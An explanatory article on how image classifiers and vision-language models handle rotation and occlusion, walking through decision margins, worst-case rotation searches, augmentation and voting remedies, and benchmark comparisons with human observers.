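A very short move can't change the answer, whatever its direction. A move of length $\|\delta\|$ reduces the lead $m_j$ over class $j$ by at most $\|w_a - w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, so the answer stays the same while $\|\delta\|$ is below $m_j/\|w_a - w_j\|$ for every $j$. In the example this limit is 0.5, and whether a longer move changes the answer depends on its direction. With more than two classes, the new answer need not be the original runner-up, because the move may be toward a third class.

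The safe distance can be very small. CLIP can classify pictures without a trained final layer, by computing the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector of a caption for each class. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses these similarities as class scores. If all vectors have length one, each caption's vector acts as $w_j$. Suppose a picture has similarity 0.30 to "a cat" and 0.25 to "a dog", and the two captions have similarity 0.8 to each other. The captions then lie $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ apart, and the safe distance is $0.05/0.63 \approx 0.08$. A transformed copy at that distance has a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the original picture, so a copy with similarity 0.99 to the original could be classified as either.

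Distance is more useful for predicting accuracy over many pictures. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* scored each image by how far apart its edited versions lay in feature space. Across six CLIP and DINOv2 models, average accuracy on the edited versions varied roughly linearly with this score. This is consistent with the margin condition, because longer moves cross a boundary more often when margins and directions vary from picture to picture. The nine kinds of edit included JPEG compression, brightness changes and blurring, but not rotation.

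When a picture rotates gradually, the margin is a function of the angle. If the features move in a circle, as $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$, the same weight difference (2, 0) with an offset of −1 gives a margin of $2\cos k\theta - 1$, which is 1 for the upright picture. With $k=1$, the answer stays the same up to 60° in either direction. With $k=4$, it stays the same up to 15°, changes between 15° and 75°, and is correct again around 90°. Both encoders trace the same circle, but the one with $k=4$ crosses the boundary more often as the picture turns.

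### Searching for the worst rotation

Trained networks fail at scattered angles. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested the classifiers of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They rotated images by up to 30° either way and also shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction, which was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. They filled any gaps with black pixels.

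They searched this range for mistakes in three ways. The simplest was to draw 10 random combinations of angle and shift and keep the one on which the network did worst. The second was a gradient search, which started from a random combination and took 200 small steps in the direction that most increased the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The most thorough was a grid search, which tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The share of pictures that the network classifies correctly in all 775 cases is an estimate of its worst-case accuracy.

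| Accuracy of the standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |

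Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Rotations alone reduced accuracy more than shifts alone on every dataset, although the two searches covered similar numbers of settings (31 and 25). Worst-case accuracy may be even lower, since a finer grid could reveal errors between the points tested.

Some pictures fail often and others almost never, as one would expect if some start much closer to a boundary. When each ImageNet photograph was tested on ten random combinations, 47.8% were classified correctly every time. If every photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly on each independent draw, only about 1% would have passed all ten. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern in the grid results, where most pictures failed at only a few combinations but a substantial minority failed at 20% or more of them.

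For 50 random ImageNet photographs, they also plotted every angle at which the network went wrong. These angles lay in separate groups with correct answers in between, rather than in one continuous block beyond some threshold, so the network can be right at 30° and wrong at 10°. The example with $k=4$ would lead us to expect this pattern if the feature vector crosses a boundary repeatedly.

Missing corners do not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained and tested on pictures inside a black frame wide enough that nothing left the image. Accuracy still fell from 92% to 7% in the worst case on CIFAR-10, and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet. The way the corners are filled does affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on rotated pictures with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 60% when the test pictures also had black corners, but 41% when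 mirrored content filled the corners, because the network had partly adapted to the way the program drew the rotation.

### Why gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search found slightly fewer mistakes than trying a single random angle and shift, and on ImageNet only slightly more. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the angle or shift, so following it leads to the nearest peak of the loss, where the search stops. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss over angles and shifts, they found many low peaks at which the network still answered correctly. On MNIST they also found wide flat regions with no slope to follow.

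Gradient search works much better for the more familiar attack, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount. That attack can adjust thousands of pixels independently, while a rotation with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, so the search has few ways to escape a low local maximum of the loss. Having only three numbers also makes a grid search practical.

Training a network to resist tiny pixel changes does not protect it against rotation and shifting. Networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained this way had worst-case accuracies of 1.2% on MNIST and 6.0% on CIFAR-10 when images were rotated and shifted. The training makes the answer stable for images within a small pixel distance of the original, but even a modest rotation moves an image much farther than that. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotation and shifting, the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

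### Training on the worst case, and voting

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which here means randomly rotating and shifting the training pictures. It raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by less than two percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original photographs by ten. The ImageNet network trained this way did better on randomly transformed photographs (68.6%) than on untouched ones (66.0%).

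Engstrom and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing which transformed copies the network learns from. Each time a picture comes up in training, the network classifies 10 random versions of it and learns only from the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long. One likely reason for the improvement is that the network already classifies many random versions correctly, while the worst of ten is more often close to a decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

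Their third remedy needs no retraining. The program makes several copies of the test picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the label that the network gives most often. This can help because the mistakes are scattered, so a picture that the network gets wrong at one angle may be labeled correctly at most nearby angles.

| ImageNet network | Original pictures | Worst case | Original pictures, voting | Worst case, voting |
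|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 31.4% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 32.9% | 72.4% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.1% | 52.8% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Voting helps only if the network classifies most of the copies correctly. With the standard MNIST network, voting lowered worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy on original pictures from 93% to 80%, because even mild rotations caused many mistakes. Worst-of-10 training makes predictions on the copies more reliable, and combining it with voting raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is up from 31%, but the same system classifies 75% of the original photographs correctly, so rotation and shifting still lower its accuracy by about 18 points.

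### Newer measurements

Accuracy under rotation is also low in more recent tests, even without a search for the worst case. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used SI-Score, a benchmark of objects from ImageNet pasted onto other backgrounds at various angles. Without correction, a ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of the pictures correctly and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified 38.8% correctly. Averaging the predictions over transformed copies, a method similar to voting, raised these figures to 54.9% and 49.5%. The unfamiliar backgrounds probably account for some of the errors, so the scores don't measure the effect of rotation alone. Both model designs are also several years old.

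Singhal and colleagues attribute part of the problem to "photographer's bias", the tendency of people to take and publish mostly upright, well-lit pictures. Training a network on such pictures does little to keep the feature vector of a tilted object on the correct side of the boundary. Even CLIP misclassifies objects seen from uncommon viewpoints.

*What DINO saw* trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features, so the final layer is known to be linear in this case. The classifier did badly after a quarter-turn, and flipping the picture upside down lowered its score almost as much, from 0.762 to 0.476. A version without positional encoding, the information the network normally receives about each patch's place in the picture, did no better under a quarter-turn, falling from 0.757 to 0.436. The features that describe each patch's content must therefore change enough to cross the linear layer's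 boundaries.

None of these tests changes the aspect ratio of a photograph. The margin condition applies to stretching in the same way, but accuracy under rotation is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy under stretching, since a stretch can move the features in a different direction than a rotation does.

### Information that the answer does not use

In the two-class example, the move (0, 3) left the class scores, and therefore the label, unchanged because the final layer gives the second feature no weight. A final layer with the weights (0, 1) would detect the move. Keeping a label under rotation requires a final layer that ignores the direction in which rotation moves the features, while identifying the rotation requires one that responds to that direction. The rotated-text experiments of Mason and colleagues suggest that a single encoder can support both tasks.

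This distinction is easy to observe in vision-language models (VLMs), which pass image features to a language model that answers a question. The same features can serve many tasks, but the answer may not reflect information the features contain.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested both stages. It first compared the features of written characters with those of their rotated copies. Similarity stayed high up to about 30° and then declined, most steeply for DINOv2. SigLIP (another encoder trained on images and text) and the encoder inside the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept higher similarities at large angles. The paper then gave six VLMs pairs of pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half of the pairs and of something else in the other half. The pictures included photographs and sketches of seven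 kinds of object, English letters, and handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters from 50 scripts.

| GPT-5.2 | Rotated copies recognised | Different pictures rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Omniglot characters | 70.2% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 95.1% | 74.3% |
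| Handwritten English letters | 39.1% | 96.6% | 67.8% |

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* concludes that the models depend on recognising what a picture shows and do badly when they have to compare shapes alone. The gap between photographs and characters fits this conclusion, because a model can tell a photograph of a dog from one of a guitar by naming what each shows. But the tests also used different angles, with quarter-turns and half-turns for the photographs and sketches and 10° to 90° for the characters. Familiarity does not explain everything either, since GPT-5.2 recognised fewer rotated English letters than rotated Omniglot characters. Part of that difference arises because it answered yes more often to Omniglot pairs, including 19% of those that showed different characters.

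Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 2% of the rotated Omniglot characters and answered "no" to almost everything. Because its encoder gives rotated copies fairly similar features, the paper suggests that the signal is lost when the encoder and language model work together. Supporting that inference would require comparing the similarity of rotated copies with that of unrelated characters. Rotation also doesn't explain all of the model's errors, because it rejected 37% of Omniglot pairs in which the two pictures were identical.

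Changing the prompt gives better evidence that a model can have information it doesn't use. When the question followed two solved examples from other scripts, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of rotated Malayalam characters instead of 34%, while its rate of correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. For Braille, recognition rose from 8% to 73% and correct rejections fell from 100% to 92%. The examples didn't change the encoder or the test pictures, so the model must already have had much of the information it needed. Other models benefited less. Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 6% to 51% on Malayalam but also began to accept a third of the wrong pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Pro got slightly worse.

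The six models scored between 94.5% and 100% at naming the objects in the photographs and drawings. These scores are little evidence of whether rotation changes the models' labels, because each question showed the upright picture beside the rotated one and offered only seven possible answers.

### Naming the angle

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked more directly how far a picture had been turned counter-clockwise: 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Guessing would score 0.25. The scores below are for a set of 50 pictures.

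| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, since the benchmark excluded pictures that at least two of its three human judges got wrong. Even so, the models' errors suggest that they have trouble telling which way a picture was turned. GPT-5 averages 0.50 over the two sideways positions, which is what it would score if it always noticed that a picture lay on its side and then guessed the direction. In a separate test with only two options, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 counter-clockwise turns and for 259 of 300 clockwise ones, so its answers contained almost no information about the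 direction.

Niu and colleagues consider whether the encoder fails to supply the direction of rotation or the language model fails to use it. An encoder that treats mirror images alike would cause confusion between 90° and 270° turns. The mirror image of a picture turned counter-clockwise is the mirrored picture turned clockwise, so if the scene looks much the same in a mirror, such an encoder would give the two turns nearly the same features. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs weakly supports this explanation. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 0.8, but every gain at 90° came with a loss at 270°, and vice versa.

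A voting method made GPT-4o much more accurate. The program turned each test picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked about all four versions, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. The four accuracy scores became 0.86, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.86. The method works because one of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises both. The improvement doesn't show whether the features of the original sideways picture contain the direction of rotation, because the encoder also processes three new pictures.

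### Predicting what a rotation would show

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed VLMs an image of a short string and asked what someone would read after turning it by 180°, without showing them the rotated image. The correct answer reverses the order and replaces each character with its upside-down counterpart, so 168 would become 891. Rotation usually changes the correct reading of a string, unlike the label of a photographed dog.

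Seven of the nine models could read both the original and the rotated images with about 89% to 99% accuracy. But the best model predicted the rotated reading in only 6.14% of cases, and prompts that explained the rotation rule did not consistently help. On a smaller set of 68 images whose meaning changes upside down, the models predicted between 9% and 26% of the new meanings.

Wang and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B to see where the answer goes wrong. When the model was predicting the rotated reading, its state was closer to its state when reading the rotated image than to its state when working out the rotation from typed text. They then subtracted the original string's score from the rotated string's score at each layer. In the late layers, this margin shifted towards the original string. They interpret this to mean that the state moves some way towards the rotated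 image, but the original string, which is visible to the model, still scores higher at the end.

Shared wording and the presence of an image could account for some of the similarity between states, which weakens it as evidence. The closest match came from a prompt that also mentioned a 180° rotation and included an image, while the typed version had no image. The models also did badly when they received the string as typed text, so the task is hard even without vision. Their poor performance shows that they cannot reliably carry out the transformation, but it is no evidence that they would mislabel a rotated photograph.

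## What happens when part of an object is hidden?

An occluder removes evidence about the object and adds patterns of its own that may point to another class. A grey card and a leafy branch can hide the same pixels of a parked car, but the branch also adds leaves and twigs to the picture. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, compared such cases using a classifier trained on unobstructed photographs to distinguish car models. Foliage and rubble lowered its accuracy far more than plain grey shapes did. Smoke, which has little texture, lowered it less than foliage or rubble did.

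### How each harm moves the features

Suppose an encoder divides the picture into patches, computes a vector for each patch, and averages the vectors. If an occluder covers a share $q$ of the patches, and patches don't affect one another, the correct class's lead over a rival becomes

$$m = (1-q)\,m_{\text{vis}} + q\,m_{\text{occ}},$$

where $m_{\text{vis}}$ is the average lead from the visible patches and $m_{\text{occ}}$ the average lead from the covered ones (leaving out the offset). Take $m_{\text{vis}} = 2$. A neutral occluder with $m_{\text{occ}} = 0$ reduces the lead to 1.2 when it covers 40% of the picture, but cannot make it negative. An occluder that resembles the rival class, with $m_{\text{occ}} = -3$, brings the lead to zero at the same coverage.

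ResNet-50 ends with an average of this kind, which gives every position the same weight whatever it shows. Vision transformers use attention instead. The network gives each patch a relevance score $a_i$ that depends on the picture, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

If the occluder's patches have attention scores 3 lower than the others, each gets about a twentieth of the weight of any other patch. At 40% coverage, the occluder then has 3% of the total weight, and the lead in the example is 1.84 instead of zero. Attention reduces the influence of the added patterns, but it can't restore the information hidden by the occluder.

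Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, provided the early evidence for this difference. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 square patches and blacked out a random selection. With half the patches black, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the photographs correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, still classified 70% correctly. A larger version, DeiT-B, classified 37% correctly with nine-tenths of the patches black.

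They also measured how closely the final features of the covered photographs correlated with those of the originals.

| Share of patches blacked out | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

In DeiT-B, the early layers attended to the whole picture, while the later ones attended mainly to the patches that were still visible. Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to attention that adapts to the picture, rather than to the use of known patch positions to reconstruct the missing patches. They base this on a test in which they shuffled the patches and a transformer without any position information still performed reasonably well.

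The black squares matched the transformers' patches exactly, so no patch contained both object and occluder, which is the easiest case for attention. Unlike the ResNet-50, the transformers had also been trained with heavy data augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Mistaking the mask for an object

Half a photograph may still contain usable evidence, despite the score of 0.1%. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines ResNet-50's predictions when random patches of a photograph are black. The predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". These mistakes are understandable, since a photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original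 object. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

For comparison, a small vision transformer was given only the uncovered patches of each image. A transformer accepts any number of patches, so it can process an image with gaps. A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so something has to fill the hole. With the covered patches deleted, the transformer usually kept its answer or switched to a related class.

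Retraining gives the clearest evidence that the unfamiliar pattern added to the images, rather than the missing information, caused most of ResNet-50's original failure. When Jain and colleagues trained it on photographs with half their patches blacked out, its answers became much steadier, even though the remaining pixels contained no more information than before.

Changing the colour of the covering is another way to separate the two harms. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid horizontal bars over 80 photographs, always in the same places. The bars were black, coloured like the object or coloured like the surrounding scene, so all three versions hid the same pixels. People saw a covered picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. The 165 participants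 were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Most of the loss therefore came from having bars at all. The difference between black and scene-coloured bars was small but statistically significant, while the difference between object-coloured and scene-coloured bars was not significant.

Most of the transformers also did worse with the contextual colours. The older convolutional networks did worst with neutral-coloured bars, as one would expect if unfamiliar shapes cause them more errors than the loss of a few contours does. One vision transformer classified 71 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition, while ResNet-101 did so for only 18. The models had to choose among 1,000 classes and people had a different task, so only the patterns across colours can be compared, not the scores.

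### People and models on real occlusions

Black squares and coloured bars are rare in ordinary photographs. For *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built a test called IRUO from video frames in which real things, such as other animals or plants, block the view. It has about 88,000 pictures in 23 classes, each cropped around one object, at three levels of occlusion: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. Kassaw and colleagues took models already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on only the unoccluded IRUO pictures.

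For the comparison with people, Kassaw and colleagues selected 552 pictures, eight per class at each level, leaving out blurred and very small ones. Twenty observers each labelled 200 of these. They answered a series of narrowing questions, beginning with broad categories such as "animal", so that they didn't have to remember all 23 classes. About seven people saw each picture, so Kassaw and colleagues could compare observers on the same pictures. Two observers did markedly worse than others in this comparison and were removed before the human average was computed.

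| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Share of initial accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.800 | 84% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 0.940 | 0.837 | 0.772 | 82% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | 0.886 | 0.832 | 0.734 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.587 | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.554 | 73% |
| ViT-B | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.614 | 91% |
| CompositionalNet | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 65% |

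Swin-B is a transformer. Mixup is a training method that blends two pictures, and CutMix is one that pastes a piece of one picture into another. The best model came within three points of people at both levels of occlusion. With only 184 pictures per level, that gap could be partly chance. Removing the two weakest observers widened it slightly.

A classifier can lose accuracy slowly and still be inaccurate. One that always guessed at random, for example, would keep 100% of its initial accuracy. Judged by the last column, ViT-B is the most robust entry in the table, ahead of people, but it starts so low that Swin-B is more accurate at every level.

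ViT-B's slow decline also disappears in the full IRUO test set of some 26,000 pictures, where its accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.477, a loss of 32 points. Swin-B with Mixup fell from 0.894 to 0.597, a loss of 30. All fourteen combinations of model and training method lost between 29 and 35 points. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of them has a particular advantage under occlusion, and that a model's accuracy on unobstructed pictures largely predicts its rank on obstructed ones. This seems to conflict with the enormous gap that Naseer and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, but that gap appeared with scattered black squares, a pattern that ResNet-50 classifies as a crossword. A real occluder usually covers one connected region and looks like things the networks were trained on.

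Kassaw and colleagues also covered unoccluded pictures with white boxes, black boxes, noise, zebra stripes and pasted objects. The models ranked in much the same order whichever occluder was used, but their accuracy varied. With more than half the object hidden, Swin-B with Mixup scored 0.789 under black boxes and 0.731 under pasted objects, compared with 0.597 for real occlusions. Some of that gap may come from the photographs themselves, because crowded scenes are probably harder in other ways too. Artificial occluders are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating their accuracy.

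One result in this experiment counts against the idea that attention alone provides robustness. Black boxes over less than half the object lowered ViT-B from 0.800 to 0.367, while DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture, stayed at 0.862. ResNet-50 fell only to 0.755. If the ViT-B result is sound, whether a transformer learns to discount an occluder depends on its training.

### Fences, leaves and small holes

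Many real occluders are full of holes. Kassaw and colleagues defined an occluder's diffuseness as the average share of a covering pixel's neighbours that don't belong to the occluder. Diffuseness is very low for a solid box and high for a wire fence. To test its effect, they covered pictures with grey boxes, grids of straight lines, or slanting lines, and recruited new observers to compare with Swin-B.

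Swin-B did about as well as people when solid boxes hid most of the picture, but it fell behind by roughly nine percentage points when lines and grids hid the same amount. A second experiment covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture with squares 1 to 16 pixels wide. Squares of 4 pixels or less lowered Swin-B's accuracy more than people's, but at 16 pixels the two were nearly level. Each experiment had only five observers and 250 pictures, and the lines and grids were computer-drawn rather than real fences, so the sizes of the gaps are rough estimates.

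A possible explanation is that attention works on patches. If a transformer uses 16-pixel patches and half the picture is covered by 16-pixel squares aligned with them, half the patches show only the object and the network can ignore the rest. If the squares are instead 4 pixels wide and evenly spread, every patch contains eight hidden cells and eight visible ones, so the network can't discount the occluder without also discounting the object. Kassaw and colleagues saw attention to the visible parts weaken in a vision transformer's attention maps as the squares became smaller than a patch. Swin-B begins with 4-pixel patches, which matches the square size at which its performance began to drop.

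### A test on which models beat people

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite ranking. Its benchmark distorts ImageNet photographs in six ways meant to be rare even in the huge web datasets used to train recent models. Two of the six are forms of occlusion. "Geometric Shapes" scatters 150 to 1,000 coloured figures over the image, and "Stickers" scatters 100 to 1,200 small squares cut from other photographs. Across five levels of strength, the shapes hide 62% to 93% of the object, and the stickers hide 66% to 92%.

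Nineteen students viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark room and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". Guessing would be right 6% of the time.

| Accuracy, averaged over five strengths | Geometric Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| ViT-H, trained on web images | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 36.5% |
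| Best person | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 11.8% | 43.8% |

The best model was twice as accurate as the best person on shapes and well ahead on stickers, but models in general did not do this well. Of the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list detailed scores, 11 beat the average person on shapes and only 6 did on stickers. ResNet-50's accuracy on stickers was close to chance.

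Li and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures, as masked autoencoders do, may have prepared some models for this test. EVA-G was trained that way, but so was BEiT-v2-L, which beat people on stickers but fell to 12% on shapes. This training evidently doesn't protect a model from every kind of occlusion.

The researchers think the successful models probably use the background. When stickers hide nine-tenths of a boat, a few strips of water may still be visible, and water makes "boat" a good guess. People and models also make different mistakes. Their agreement scored below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. The covered pictures still contain a good deal of information, since ViT-H reached about 90% accuracy on shapes after fine-tuning on pictures with the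 same distortions.

Several differences between the two tests could account for the reversal:

- **Background.** IRUO crops each picture around the object, which removes much of the scene that could give the answer away. LAION-C keeps it.
- **Amount hidden.** LAION-C hides at least 60% of the object even at its mildest setting, so people have little of the object to go on.
- **Time.** IRUO's observers had about an hour for 200 pictures, or 18 seconds each, instead of 2.5 seconds.
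- **Training.** IRUO's models began with ImageNet, while many of LAION-C's strongest had learned from far larger web collections.

Neither test varies these factors one at a time, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Background matters most for interpreting the scores. A model that labels a photo "boat" because of the water may be right without recognising any part of the boat, and it would fail on a boat parked in a driveway. IRUO is the better test of recognising the visible part of an object, while LAION-C measures how well a model can guess the label from everything still visible in the photograph.

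### Looking for the parts, or for the occluder

If an object's parts are recognisable on their own, a classifier could identify the visible ones and treat the rest as unknown. CompositionalNet does this by grouping a convolutional network's features into clusters, which serve as a dictionary of parts, and then classifying the feature at each position as belonging to an object class or to an occluder. It outperformed ordinary convolutional networks in earlier tests on vehicles, but on IRUO it came last at both levels of real occlusion, behind even the much simpler VGG-16. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the method works poorly on IRUO's greater variety of scenes and objects. A dictionary of parts such as wheels and windows may work better for a few kinds of vehicle than for objects as varied as parrots, cats and people.

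*Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) also reports that CACN, a specialised model that had handled partly hidden objects on one dataset, did significantly worse on photographs of occluded groceries, perhaps because the earlier dataset was easier.

Part-based methods have had more success at separating overlapping objects. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) presents ECO-Net and tests how well it fills in the hidden parts of objects by comparing its output with the complete objects. ECO-Net did much better than the earlier methods tested, which often confused the borders of overlapping objects. These scores are weak evidence of how well it would classify objects, because filling in a shape is a different task from naming it.

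OASIC models the occluder's effect instead of the object's parts. It needs no list of possible occluders and works in four steps.

1. **Find the occluder.** An existing method, AnomalyDINO, stores DINOv2 features from clean reference photographs, one for each class. It compares every part of the new picture with this store and gives parts that match nothing a high anomaly score. The result is a map $A$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
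2. **Grey it out.** The program picks a threshold for each picture by Otsu's method, which chooses the value that best separates the scores into a low and a high group. It paints every pixel above the threshold a uniform mid-grey.
3. **Estimate the severity.** The average of the map, $\hat{s} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}$ for a picture of $H \times W$ pixels, serves as an estimate of how much is hidden.
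4. **Choose a classifier.** OASIC keeps eleven fine-tuned copies of one DINOv2-based model. Each copy has trained on pictures with grey masks covering anywhere from nothing up to its own maximum, which is 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. With an estimate of 0.57, the program uses the copy whose maximum is 60%.

Greying out addresses the misleading patterns, and choosing the classifier addresses the missing evidence. The grey would be an unfamiliar pattern to an ordinary network, as black squares are to ResNet-50, but every copy here with a maximum above zero was trained on it. Gijzen and colleagues found that a copy tends to do best on pictures near its maximum, so a single copy trained on the whole range is not the best choice for every picture.

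The performance measure was the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion severity. OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a model trained on cars covered by foliage, and 23.7 points higher than one trained on clean photographs. Greying out and model selection each helped, and combining them worked best.

The attention maps from the same experiments show that a transformer does not always ignore what hides an object. When grey shapes covered part of the car, the classifier's attention stayed on the visible parts, but when foliage or rubble covered it, attention often shifted to the occluder. A network can discount a hidden patch if it has learned that such patches are irrelevant, but it may treat a detailed texture as relevant.

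All of these results come from Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, with computer-generated occluders added. The occluders were smooth random shapes filled with cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. Real branches, by contrast, have depth and cast shadows. A real car may also be hidden by another car, which the detector would not flag as anomalous because its reference photographs all show cars. The method also needs clean reference pictures of the right classes.

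The detector becomes less accurate as more of the picture is covered, which is when it is needed most. A score of 100 means that it ranks every occluded pixel above every visible one, and 50 is chance. For rubble, its score fell from 94 with a fifth of the picture covered to 58 with four-fifths covered. For foliage, it fell from 96 to 67, below the score of a rival program that was given the word "vegetation" as a prompt.

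Severity estimates can be wrong even when the map is fairly good. If covered pixels average 0.8 on the map and visible ones 0.2, the average for a picture that is 90% covered is 0.74, so OASIC picks the copy trained for up to 70%. Gijzen and colleagues found the simple average good enough in their tests, though other objects and occluders might need a correction.

### How people complete hidden objects

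People usually perceive a cat behind a fence as one whole cat rather than as separate strips. Psychologists call this amodal completion. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) asked how much of an object people need to see to complete it, and what the brain does during that process.

Volunteers saw random fragments of pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose one of the five categories. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% by guessing. They could also categorise unfamiliar shapes from fragments, so they did not need experience of those particular objects.

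People did better when a visible black surface covered the missing parts than when the fragments stood alone, presumably because the surface showed which edges belonged to the object and which only marked where the view was blocked. OASIC's grey mask may give its classifiers similar information, since they have learned what a grey region means.

Completion seems to take extra time. In some trials, a noise pattern replaced the picture almost immediately, a technique called backward masking. This severely impaired recognition from fragments but hardly affected recognition of whole objects, except at the very shortest exposures. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) had already reported the same difference. The usual interpretation is that whole objects need only one quick pass of signals from the eye through successive visual areas, while fragments need recurrent processing,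 in which signals also travel sideways or back and the brain revises its first result. On this view, the noise interrupts the recurrent processing.

Recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients fit that account. Responses to fragments still distinguished between categories, but they typically came about 50 milliseconds later than responses to whole objects. Backward masking also tended to impair recognition more for pictures that produced later responses (a correlation of 0.37). That correlation is based on two electrodes, and the masking data came from different people than the recordings.

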